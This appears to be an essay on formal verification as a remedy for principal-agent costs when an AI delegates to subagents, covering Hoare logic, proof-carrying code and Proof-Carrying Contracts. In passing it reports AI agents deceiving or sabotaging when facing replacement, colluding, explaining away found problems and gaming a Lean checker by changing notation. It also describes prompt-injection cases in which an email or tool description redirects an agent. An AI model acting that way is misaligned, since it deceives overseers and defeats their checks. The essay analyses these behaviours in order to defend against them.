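# Can Formal Verification of Delegated Programs Remove Agency Costs Inside a Single AI?

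## Delegation inside one AI, and what a proof about a program says

Delegation means giving a task to a person or program that will make some of the decisions involved. Economists call the one who gives the task the principal and the one who takes it on the agent. They have mostly studied human principals and agents, such as owners and managers or patients and doctors, but an AI can be a principal too. It may split a job among subordinate programs, called subagents here, and a subagent may do something that the central part of the AI would not have chosen. Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification in every case its model allows. An AI that could verify its subagents before running them might need to supervise them much less.

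The proposal matters most for an AI with a single objective. Such an AI could arise when several AIs merge by combining their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) into one that all of them accept. The writer Wei Dai has argued that this would spare them most of the agency costs of a human firm. A merged AI has no shareholders or rival departments, but it still has to delegate work. Suppose it runs a laboratory and uses a purchasing subagent to buy supplies. The subagent is a program that receives a budget, compares offers and places orders.

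### Why one AI would still delegate

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy runs on, because so much of it is local and short-lived. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how much of that argument survives if AI makes every decision. Some of it does, because signals travel no faster than light and links fail, so a local program can react sooner and more dependably than a distant controller. Trading firms already place their algorithms next to the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to act alone because a message from Earth takes minutes to arrive. The purchasing subagent also has to act alone if an offer lapses before the center can reply.

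Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nonetheless expect AI to favor centralization on balance, because it turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy and process. Engineering practice partly supports them. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments a single agent frequently did better work than a set of specialist subagents, often faster and at lower cost. The same guide recommends subagents when several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context window (the text a language model can take into account at once). In an extreme case described by Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, one lead agent divided a mathematical proof among 999 helpers. A merged AI would presumably delegate less than a human firm of the same size, but still a good deal.

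### Agency costs and moral hazard

The standard account of what delegation costs comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define agency costs as the sum of three things:

- monitoring, which is what the principal spends to limit the agent's straying;
- bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad;
- residual loss, which is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

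Jensen and Meckling count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, in addition to observation, so the purchasing subagent's spending limit is a form of monitoring. If the subagent's supplier attaches evidence that the program obeys the limit, the cost of producing that evidence is a bonding cost. If the subagent stays within the limit but buys poor filters, the harm to the laboratory is residual loss. These costs can arise outside a firm. Jensen and Meckling find agency costs at every level of an organization and in any cooperative effort, including the writing of their own paper.

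Moral hazard is a narrower idea. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* defines it as requiring both that the principal and agent have a conflict of interest over some action and that the principal either cannot observe that action or cannot verify it in court. The name comes from insurance, where a homeowner with fire cover has less reason to be careful. Arrow (1984) explains in *The Economics of Agency* that the insurer cannot infer carelessness from a fire because the outcome depends partly on chance. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, similarly describes the agent's private action as shifting the probabilities of the outcomes.

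*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a numerical example of this. A gold mine yields either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger yield from one third to two thirds, but the employer sees only the gold. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing by working hard and so shirks, and the employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger yield makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

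The economic idea of shirking can apply to programs, even though they do not get tired. Holmstrom (2018) cautions in his Nobel lecture against taking the word "effort" literally, since the model fits many kinds of hidden choice. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent secretly picks which language model to use and how many tokens (small chunks of text) to use for an answer. Quality rises with the number of tokens x as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the ceiling for that language model and k sets how quickly quality approaches it. The agent receives a share α of the value and pays c per token, with c measured relative to the value of the task, so it stops at x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c). An agent that kept the whole value would use another (1/k) ln(1/α) tokens, and that shortfall is the effect of the hidden choice.

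Sreenivas and Larson assume parties with separate economic identities. Inside a merged AI, the subagent has no funds of its own, so α and c belong to the same account and this source of conflict disappears.

### Whether a subagent's aims can diverge

Hidden action is easy to find inside one AI, but it is doubtful that there is a conflict of interest. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems of several AI agents have both. Their case for hidden action is strong, because a supervising model does not share its subagents' context windows, cannot infer their intentions from their parameters, and usually has no access to their reasoning. They consider the objection that better technology could make everything visible, and reply that a supervisor that took in everything its subagents did would have little reason to delegate.

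The argument for the second condition relies on tests in which language models deceived or sabotaged, often in simulated settings where the model faced replacement. These tests are evidence that trained systems can acquire aims nobody gave them. They are weaker evidence about a merged AI, which might build its subagents by other means. However, aims could diverge even within a merged AI in at least three ways.

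A subagent's objective most commonly differs from the center's because it has been simplified. The center may be unable to write its whole objective into every subagent, or doing so may take too many resources. Arrow observes the same pressure in human contracts, where people settle for simple terms because complicated ones take effort to state, understand and verify. A purchasing subagent told to minimize price will buy the cheapest filters even if they fail in a month, which meets its own objective but not the center's.

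The merged AI could also train the subagent, which is the route that worries Rauba and colleagues. If it rewards good purchases, the subagent may learn to favor whatever correlated with reward, such as large orders or a particular seller.

Aims can also change after deployment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, stresses that the agent does not stay fixed once a task is delegated. For example, a purchasing subagent that keeps learning from sellers may have different priorities by the end of the year. A proof about the program as first installed covers the later program only if it also covers the updates.

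A subagent that misreads a decimal point and orders a thousand filters instead of ten has made an honest error rather than created moral hazard, because it has no aim of its own. The loss may still count as an agency cost, since Jensen and Meckling define residual loss by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones for the principal, whatever the reason. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* likewise includes a separate term for the loss from an agent's limited view. The cause of the loss matters when choosing a remedy. A bonus might change a self-interested agent's behavior, but it would not prevent a misread decimal point. A proof that the program cannot exceed its budget rules out overspending in both cases, because it covers what the program can do, regardless of why.

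In real systems, conflicts of aims are hard to tell apart from innocent mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) studied agents that built a sepsis triage tool and a news recommender, and wrote consulting proposals. Models that behaved safely alone behaved less safely in teams. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which doesn't fit clearly into either category. Agents checked less often for failures of the whole system and explained away problems they found. Having the agents criticize each other's work did not reliably help, but a designated safety lead and a written safety specification did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a wider range of problems among groups of its Claude models, from coordination failures to collusion and sabotage, and warns that harmless individual quirks may compound.

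### How a proof about a program works

A programmer normally gains confidence in a program by testing it on some cases, which leaves other cases untested. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the alternative, proof, to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that most later work builds on.

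A Hoare triple has the form P {Q} R, where Q is a program. The precondition, P, is a statement about the program's variables before it runs, and the postcondition, R, is a statement about them afterward. The triple means that if P is true at the start, R will be true when Q finishes. P and R together form the specification, and a proof of the triple establishes only what the specification states.

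Hoare uses four rules. The rule for assignment works backward. For a statement about x to be true after the instruction x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must be true before it. The rule of consequence allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition. The rule of composition joins two programs end to end when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. Loops are the hard part because they may run any number of times. The rule for them requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and that each pass leaves true, so it remains true however many passes the loop makes.

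Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with remainder 17 and quotient 0, then repeatedly subtracts 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient. The remainder and quotient go from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), where the program stops because 2 is less than 5. The invariant, which holds at every stage, is that 17 equals the remainder plus 5 times the quotient.

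The same example shows a limit that Hoare himself points out. His triple guarantees a correct result only if the program finishes. If the divisor is zero, this program subtracts zero forever, but the triple remains true because no run finishes with a wrong result.

### Verifying the purchasing subagent

Suppose that the purchasing subagent has ranked n offers, and that price(i) is the price of the i-th. It buys down the list and stops at the first offer that it cannot afford:

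```
spent := 0; i := 1;
while i ≤ n and spent + price(i) ≤ budget do
    (spent := spent + price(i); i := i + 1)
```

Each pass through the loop places one order. The precondition is that the budget is at least zero, and the postcondition and loop invariant are both spent ≤ budget.

1. At the start, the assignment rule turns "spent ≤ budget after spent := 0" into "0 ≤ budget before it", which is the precondition. Setting i to 1 makes no difference, because i does not occur in the invariant.
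2. Now take one pass, working backward from its end. Adding 1 to i again makes no difference. For spent ≤ budget to hold after the program adds price(i), the inequality spent + price(i) ≤ budget must hold before. The program enters the loop only when that is true.
3. One pass therefore preserves the invariant. By the loop rule it still holds when the loop ends, and composition joins the loop to the two opening instructions.

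That completes the proof. The triple covers only the end of the run, but the laboratory wants the subagent never to overspend. The invariant ensures this because it holds after every pass and no other instruction in the loop changes the total. The limit therefore holds even if the program halts halfway. The argument also works for any list of offers and any way of ranking them.

The guarantee depends on how the computer adds. Hoare describes a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and on which, under one convention, 3 + 1 wraps around to 0. If a subagent on that machine has spent its whole budget of 3 and is offered another item at a price of 1, the test compares 0 with 3 and passes. The subagent buys the item and records its total as 0, though it has now paid out 4. The invariant still holds for the variable "spent", but that variable no longer matches the money. The remedy is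 to add to the invariant that "spent" equals the true sum of the prices paid. The proof then fails on the wraparound machine, which reveals the fault before anyone runs the program. Real machines have far more numbers, though not infinitely many. The compiler and the hardware also have to behave as assumed. Computer scientists use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean.

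It is easy to add one clause to a specification but harder to specify a whole task. For example, a program that bought nothing would satisfy this specification.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A verifier is a procedure that approves or rejects programs. It is sound if it never approves a bad program, and complete if it approves every good one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Soundness comes first for delegation, because an unsound verifier may approve a subagent that the AI wanted to exclude. But an incomplete verifier can also make the AI lose a good subagent. For example, a verifier that requires a budget test before each purchase would reject a program that buys three cheap items without testing, even if their total could never reach the limit.

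Checking a proof takes far less ingenuity than finding one. Hoare's division proof has twelve lines, each an axiom, a lemma or the result of applying a rule to one or two earlier lines. A small program can check a line by comparing it with the pattern of the rule, without any information about what division is. Finding the proof required thinking of the invariant, which Hoare's rules do not supply.

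Proofs can be much harder to find than to check, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in 129 pages. In 2026, one researcher and dozens of AI agents took 11 days to produce Anthropic's first complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That version ran to 13 million lines. The thousand agents in Martin's account wrote a proof one seventh as long in 28.7 hours, starting with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. Both proofs took a team and a great deal of computation to find, but a computer could check each step by mechanical rules that require no insight into number theory. A merged AI could likewise leave the search for a proof to whoever wrote the purchasing subagent and run only the checker itself.

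## The case that proof removes hidden action

Optimists about verified delegation hold that a principal that has proved what its subagent will do no longer needs to watch it. Dai (2008) arrived at an early version of this idea by comparing AIs with companies in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has information that the other lacks. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs.

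Two AIs would face the same choice, but Dai expects merging to be much easier for them. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. While building it, they would check that it will try to maximize the agreed function. After that there would be no "perpetual agency costs", because there would be no manager with separate aims to supervise. Dai adds that checking an AI under construction seems much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. If Dai is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

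In 2009 Dai described how the parents might do this and called it "secure joint construction". One AI proposes a decision procedure for the joint machine, the other makes a counterproposal, and they bargain until they agree. They build the machine together, each monitoring the work, then transfer their resources to it and shut down. A critic objected that one of them has to transfer first and could be cheated. Dai replied that they could program the machine so that, if the second AI fails to transfer, it acts exactly as the first would have acted alone, so the first loses nothing.

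Other participants worked out that the agreements two AIs could enforce in this way are the joint plans that give each AI at least its security value, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Each AI submits the plan along with a fallback strategy that would hold the other to its security value, so neither gains by rejecting the plan. The AIs still have to agree on a plan, but Dai's aim was to do without courts, and he left the bargaining as a separate problem.

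Dai returned to the subject in two posts in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. It also notes that some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, in the sense that a human can shut down or change them and any subagents they create. Dai thinks such an AI could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way.

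The other post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, does not rely on the merger or even on utility functions. It describes a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that try to do what the chief executive wants. Human companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. The AGI company would avoid almost all the costs that come from differences in values, including monitoring, auditing and principal-agent problems. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

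The 2019 argument assumes that the workers share the executive's aims, and proof is one way to justify that assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most sweeping case for proof in *Provably safe systems*. They want developers to build AGIs that provably satisfy requirements set by humans, and they call this the only path that guarantees control. They expect it to become feasible soon, with advanced AI doing the formal verification and working out what computations a trained network performs.

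### From the merged AI to its subagents

Dai's 2008 claim is about the merged AI itself, whose parent AIs verify one program and then shut down. The laboratory's purchasing subagent may not exist until years later, when no parent AI is left to inspect it.

If the merged AI really maximizes the agreed function, it has an incentive to build subagents that serve that function too. But it could still build one that doesn't by mistake. To rule this out, the parents would have to verify that the AI follows a rule for delegation, as well as that it has the agreed objective. The rule might be that the AI never starts a program until its proof checker has accepted a proof that the program meets its specification, and that every program with the power to start others obeys the same rule. The rule then works like Hoare's loop invariant, because each act of delegation preserves it, however long the chain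 becomes.

The specifications also have to fit together. The purchasing subagent does not need to maximize the whole agreed function, so its specification will be narrower. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes the usual engineering approach, in which engineers write a specification and proof for each natural component, then compose these into one specification and proof for the full system. Suppose one proof shows that the purchasing subagent never exceeds its budget, and another that a treasury subagent never hands out budgets that add up to more than the laboratory's funds. If every payment comes out of one of these budgets, the laboratory can never overdraw its account. It is much less clear that anyone could write "serves the agreed function" as a specification.

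Two features of software make the extension more plausible than it would be for a human firm. First, the merged AI builds many of its subagents itself, so it can check them during construction, which Dai saw as an advantage. Second, one proof covers every identical copy of a program, whereas a company with a thousand purchasing clerks has to supervise each of them. Chlipala has argued that organizations could routinely regenerate all their code from formal specifications, without people auditing it. A merged AI could do the same whenever its requirements changed.

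The claim is harder to extend to subagents that change as they work. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, discusses this problem in detail. Institutions today can delegate only to humans, who nearly always have other desires, such as survival or status. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI systems could be more single-minded, and that their designers could test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts. It concedes that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, and that learning might shift an AI's values if its goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking.

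The study suggests several remedies:

- The institution can frequently reset a system to a well-tested state.
- Where a task requires long experience, systems with less exposure can supervise the experienced one. They may not be able to judge its every action, but they could block catastrophic ones.
- Many copies with slightly different histories can vote on a decision, which removes random drift.

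Resets combine well with proof. If the laboratory restores the purchasing subagent to its original state every night, a proof about that state and one day's changes will cover the subagent indefinitely. Supervision and voting, by contrast, are monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and the institution must spend resources on them for as long as it lasts. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that an AI could delegate faithfully, but less to the idea that a check at construction would be enough.

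### What hidden effort costs

In a simple model of how much a proof might save, the purchasing subagent can choose filters carefully, by reading the test report for every offer, or carelessly, by trusting the sellers' descriptions. Choosing carefully costs the subagent 3 and raises the chance that the filters last from 0.6 to 0.9. Filters that last are worth V to the center, and others are worth nothing. The center sees whether the filters last, but not how the subagent chose them. It can pay the subagent but cannot fine it, just as the employer in the gold-mine example of Rauba and colleagues cannot set a wage below zero. Both parties care only about expected amounts.

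Paying for failure would weaken the incentive, so the center pays w if the filters last and nothing otherwise. A careful subagent expects 0.9w − 3, and a careless one expects 0.6w. If an indifferent subagent takes care, the center needs 0.3w ≥ 3, so it must pay at least 10. At that minimum, a careful subagent's expected payment is 9. Care costs it 3, so it keeps 6 on average. Economists call this an agency rent, which is what an agent receives beyond the cost of its work because the principal cannot observe its actions.

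If the center has a proof that the subagent reads every report, it can pay 3 for the work regardless of what happens to the filters. Its expected gains are:

| Arrangement | Formula | V = 40 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no care | 0.6V | 24 | 12 |
| Payment of 10 for success, care | 0.9V − 9 | 27 | 9 |
| Payment of 3 for proven care | 0.9V − 3 | 33 | 15 |

When V is 40, a center without a proof will pay for care and expect 27. The proof raises this to 33, a saving of 6. When V is 20, paying for care would leave the center with 9, so it goes without it and expects 12. The proof makes care worthwhile and raises this to 15, a saving of 3. The proof saves nothing if V is below 10, 0.3V − 3 if V is between 10 and 30, and 6 if V is above 30, so the saving on one purchase never exceeds 6.

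In the first case, the subagent takes care with or without the proof, so the proof only shifts 6 from the subagent to the center. In the second, the laboratory gets better filters, and the total value to both parties rises from 12 to 15. A merged AI would always welcome the second kind of saving, but the first would matter to it only if the subagent would have used the 6 for something the center does not value.

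The model depends heavily on the ban on fines. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about expected amounts. With fines, the center in this example could pay 4 for success and charge 6 for failure. This would remove the rent without any proof, because a careful subagent would expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, which just covers its costs, and a careless one would expect 0.

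Fines are a worse remedy if the agent dislikes risk, the case Holmstrom studied in 1979. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the employer can observe the effort, the best contract pays a flat wage and the repairman supplies an effort of 1. If the employer cannot observe it, pay has to depend on how long the machine runs, so the repairman bears some of the risk and supplies an effort of only 1/2. Joint welfare, with the repairman's welfare given half weight, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

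When the agent's actions can be fully observed, Holmstrom's remedy is a "forcing contract", which penalizes the agent for taking the wrong action. He considered full observation generally impossible or too expensive. The optimists have a point here, because a proof can cover every run of a program before the first one, whereas human employers cannot inspect in advance everything a worker might do. Even a partial proof could help, since Holmstrom also found that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. For instance, a proof that the subagent opens every test report would be useful even if it did not show that the subagent interprets them well.

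### What payment means inside an AI

The purchasing subagent has no bank account, so its payment must take a form other than money. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that anyone who uses an agent must pay for the real resources it consumes, and that rents are extra. Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* suggests replacing the wage with computing time, so that the rent is extra computing time that an AI can use for its own purposes. In the model above, the subagent would receive an average of 9 units of computing time for work that needs 3, and spend the other 6 on something else.

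Dai asked Carlier and Davidson why imperfect monitoring should lead to rents at all, since agents who can do the same job ought to underbid one another until no rent is left. In response, they softened their claim from saying that agents will get rents to saying that they could. But competition does not remove the rent in this model. Suppose a rival subagent offers to accept 8 for success instead of 10. It would expect 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2 if it took care and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 if it did not, so the center could predict that it would be careless. The center pays 10 because a subagent paid any less would do better by being careless, however many candidates there are.

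The model no longer applies if the center can choose what the subagent wants. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post observed that people are likely to delegate to AIs by setting their motives rather than by writing contracts. A subagent that wants good filters and has no other use for computing time will read the reports without a reward. This is consistent with Holmstrom's analysis, in which the conflict arises because the agent dislikes effort. He notes that the conflict disappears if the agent does not mind effort up to some limit that it cannot exceed.

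This is a problem for the optimistic view. If the center can reliably give its subagents any aims it likes, it pays no rents, so a proof of effort saves nothing. If it cannot, perhaps because the aims come from training, there are rents to save, but proofs about such programs are also likely to be harder to find. Dai's original proposal avoids part of this problem because its proof concerns the new AI's aims rather than its effort. The proof shows the parents that they gave the new AI the aims they intended. It is worth whatever they would have lost by getting those aims wrong, which could be far more than 6.

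The model leaves out losses of that kind. Carlier and Davidson point out that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. In the example, the center knows that the subagent will either read the reports or skip them. A real subagent might do something nobody had listed, such as signing a contract that commits the laboratory for ten years. A proof can rule out such actions without a list of them. If the specification forbids commitments that exceed the budget, and the proof covers everything the program can do, then the program cannot sign a ten-year contract that exceeds the budget, even if nobody thought of that possibility.

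### Takeover by outsiders

Chlipala reasons similarly about attackers. A subagent with the right aims is not much use if a seller can take control of it. Attackers can make a program run their own code in many ways, such as sending more data than the program has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites its instructions. Defenders who try to list all such methods will miss some, and new ones keep appearing.

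Chlipala argues that a proof of correct function blocks these attacks even if the specification never mentions them. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Take any specification that forbids at least one behavior that the programming language can express. Call that behavior BAD.
2. Suppose an attacker could make the program run arbitrary code.
3. The attacker could then upload code for BAD, and the program would violate its specification.
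4. But the proof shows that no run violates the specification, so the attacker cannot have this power.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the exact sum, or only that every output be positive. Proving either rules out a complete takeover, because an attacker with full control could make the service return zero. The purchasing subagent's budget limit works the same way. Someone who could run any code on the subagent could make it overspend, so the proof that it can't overspend also rules out a complete takeover.

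The argument is less helpful against an attacker with narrower powers. Suppose a seller can alter the ranking of offers and nothing else. The subagent then buys from that seller first, at inflated prices, but still stops at its budget. The budget proof holds for any ranking, so it doesn't prevent the overpayment. If the specification also required the subagent to choose the cheapest filters that passed their tests, a program whose ranking a seller could corrupt would fail verification. But Chlipala accepts that engineers sometimes overlook whole dimensions of a specification, such as secrets that leak through a program's response time.

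With that qualification, the argument considerably strengthens the optimistic view. A hostile takeover is among the most dangerous ways an agent's aims can change after delegation. A human firm has no equivalent protection because it cannot prove that nobody will ever bribe its purchasing manager.

### Costs that remain when aims agree

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized Dai's 2019 argument about economies of scale for a newsletter. He found it compelling if developers can build human-level AIs that try to do what a particular person wants. However, he doubted that shared aims would remove the costs of different parts of an organization having different information.

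Part of the disagreement was about words. In economics, "asymmetric information" usually refers to cases where people have reasons to hide what they know. For example, a buyer will not tell a monopolist the most he would pay, because the monopolist would charge it. Dai expected this problem to disappear among copies of one AGI, which could ask one another and get honest answers. Rauba and colleagues similarly say that private information does no harm in itself in teams of AI agents whose incentives are fully aligned. Shah had in mind the effort of moving and understanding information even when everyone is honest. He had not felt at odds with the goals of the large companies he worked in, but a company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might take more effort than it was worth, even if all were loyal.

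Dai answered that an organization could avoid much of this cost by letting each division operate like a separate company. The chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when coordination would add value. Dai took this design from Hanson. The divisions could also charge one another efficient prices instead of prices that maximize their own profit. Shah objected that divisions of one firm survive or fail together, so the firm would lose the information gained from seeing which companies fail, though he guessed that this effect was small. Dai replied that the firm could keep separate accounts and close a division that made losses.

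By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had said that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly. Neither had measurements, so the relative size of the two kinds of cost is still unknown.

Shah also thought, more importantly for subagents, that Dai's argument would fail for a collection of AI services each optimized for a particular task, because the services would probably have principal-agent problems with one another. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favor a single AGI over such a collection. But a merged AI that delegates to specialized programs contains such a collection. If a purchasing subagent minimizes price and a laboratory subagent maximizes the number of experiments, their objectives will conflict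 over filters, even though both belong to an AI with one objective. Copies of the whole AI would share its values, but they might be far too expensive to use for buying filters.

Proof could reduce the conflict between the specialized subagents by restricting what each may do to the other's work. It would do less about the costs Shah described. Suppose the purchasing subagent has exactly the right aims, and the center has proved that it reads every report. If the center cancels an experiment and the message takes an hour to arrive, the subagent may spend that hour carefully choosing filters that nobody needs.

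## The case that proof should bind actions, not minds

A modest proposal for verified delegation leaves the subagent unverified and requires a proof for each action. Whatever the subagent's goals, its order goes out only if a proof shows that the order stays within the agreed limits. Optimists about verified delegation want a proof about the subagent itself, which may be hard to obtain for a program that learns.

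### Code that arrives with its own proof

The idea grew out of the problem of how a kernel, the core of an operating system, can safely run code from an untrusted application. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a solution. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer writes a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed.

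The recipient, not the producer, determines what the proof must show. It works backward from the last instruction of the program it received, much as Hoare's assignment rule does, and adds a condition wherever the program reads or writes memory. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. An application may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. For a short program that adds one to the data, the kernel derives the statement that both reads are permissible and that, if the tag is not zero, the write is too. The proof is easy because the program tests the tag before it writes. If someone alters the program in transit, the kernel will usually derive a different statement, which the old proof does not fit, but if the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe.

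Necula and Lee's main test used packet filters, which are small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application receives. They wrote four filters of 8 to 47 instructions each. A checker about five pages long verified each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters run by a standard interpreter that checked memory accesses as it went. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help. Necula and Lee considered automating that step one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

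The recipient does not have to trust the producer at all, but it still has to trust some things. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula names two of them, the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy.

The policy for packet filters restricted which memory a filter could use and ensured that it finished. It placed no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that discarded every message the application wanted would have passed. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula, calls such requirements isolation, because they keep a program from interfering with the rest of the system. Functional correctness specifies exactly what the program should compute, and usually takes the most work to prove. Most of the original research on proof-carrying code concerned isolation.

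The useless packet filter is an example of shirking without breach. An agent commits a breach if it violates a written requirement, and shirks if it violates none but serves the principal less well than it could have.

### Proving a plan before it runs

Proof-carrying code requires a proof about a whole program, which is hard to produce if the program chooses each step by consulting a language model. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), proposes that such an agent write out its plan before acting, as a short workflow of tool calls with placeholders for data it has not yet seen. A verifier checks the workflow against a security policy, and the workflow runs only if it passes.

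Meijer's main target is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakenly obeys instructions in a text it reads. A malicious email cannot add a step to the workflow, because the agent fixed the steps before it opened any mail. A deceptive tool description could still trick the agent into planning to forward the mailbox to a stranger, but the verifier would find a path from the mailbox to an outside address and reject the plan.

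In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent plans to delete every file that matches *.txt, because that takes one step instead of two. This plan meets the requirement that the two files be gone, but it would also delete any other .txt files. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. He attaches it to the deletion tool, which must leave alone any file that does not match the pattern. The specification of the user's task also needs a frame condition, such as "every other file survives", because the plan would otherwise still pass.

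Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's work, though he expects it to help. But the purchasing subagent's second order may depend on whether the first seller had stock, so a plan fixed at the start will either be cautious or list many branches.

### How Proof-Carrying Contracts work

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, ask for a proof of each action instead. The agent can reason in any way, but it has to attach a proof to each tool call showing that the call satisfies a contract. A program called the Airlock holds the tools and the credentials they need.

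1. The parties write clauses, which are conditions on the recorded state of the task that must hold at every moment. They also write a goal, which describes the finished job.
2. Each tool comes with a model of every state that a call might pass through, including failures, partial results and outside changes that occur while it runs. The model may include states that never arise, but it must not omit any that do.
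3. The agent looks at its view of the state, which may hide private details, and submits a call with a proof.
4. The Airlock forms the statement that the proof must establish, and a small proof checker compares the two. If the proof fails, nothing runs and the agent receives an error message.
5. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, correct the state or end the contract.
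6. If the agent proves that the goal holds, the Airlock makes the agreed payment without asking the client again. If the deadline comes first, it ends the contract and refunds the client.

The statement in step 4 can be written precisely. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in s may pass through s′. The agent has to prove two things about every state s that fits its view and satisfies C:

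- there is at least one s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds;
- C(s′) holds for every such s′.

Without the first condition, a call the model did not cover at all would pass, because there would be no states to check. The full version also requires both conditions to hold after a stated number of control steps, since the state may change while the agent looks for a proof.

The Airlock has to form the statement itself because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a case where agents did this in a Lean submission system by changing the notation to make the statement trivial.

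Their main example is a travel agency's AI agent that books a trip for a family. The clauses limit spending to 2,000 euros, allow only the consulate to receive the passport, and require a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for any hotel. The parties agree beforehand on a model and prompt, together called an expert, to supply the ratings. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and receives a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. It then books a hotel rated 8. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock rejects that call too, because the agent cannot prove that the stranger is an approved recipient. The Airlock can reject both calls without detecting the commission or recognizing the email as a trick.

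A fixed rule could also protect the family's budget, for example by capping each of the three nights at 600 euros. But that cap would forbid one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which cost only 1,900 in total. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their condition is the most permissive safe one, meaning that it holds for every call allowed by any other safe rule with the same models and view.

The control routine is necessary because costs can rise while the agent is thinking. Suppose the purchasing subagent has a budget of 100 and has rented computers that cost 2 a minute and take 5 minutes to shut down. The Airlock has to keep 10 in reserve for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it can safely wait only while the bill is at most 88, because the bill may reach 90 before the next check.

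### The guarantees and what they assume

The central theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument resembles the one for Hoare's loop invariant. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each later call or control step keeps them true.

The phrase "at every moment" marks a difference from *Agent Contracts*, a 2026 framework by Ye and Tan that gives agents budgets and deadlines. As Ciliberto and colleagues describe it, the framework distinguishes stopping further calls from preventing an overrun within a call. If the subagent has 50 left and places an order for 45 that turns out to carry a fee of 10, a check between calls will block the next order, but the subagent will already have overspent by 5. A proof-carrying contract requires the proof to cover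 the fee before the order goes out.

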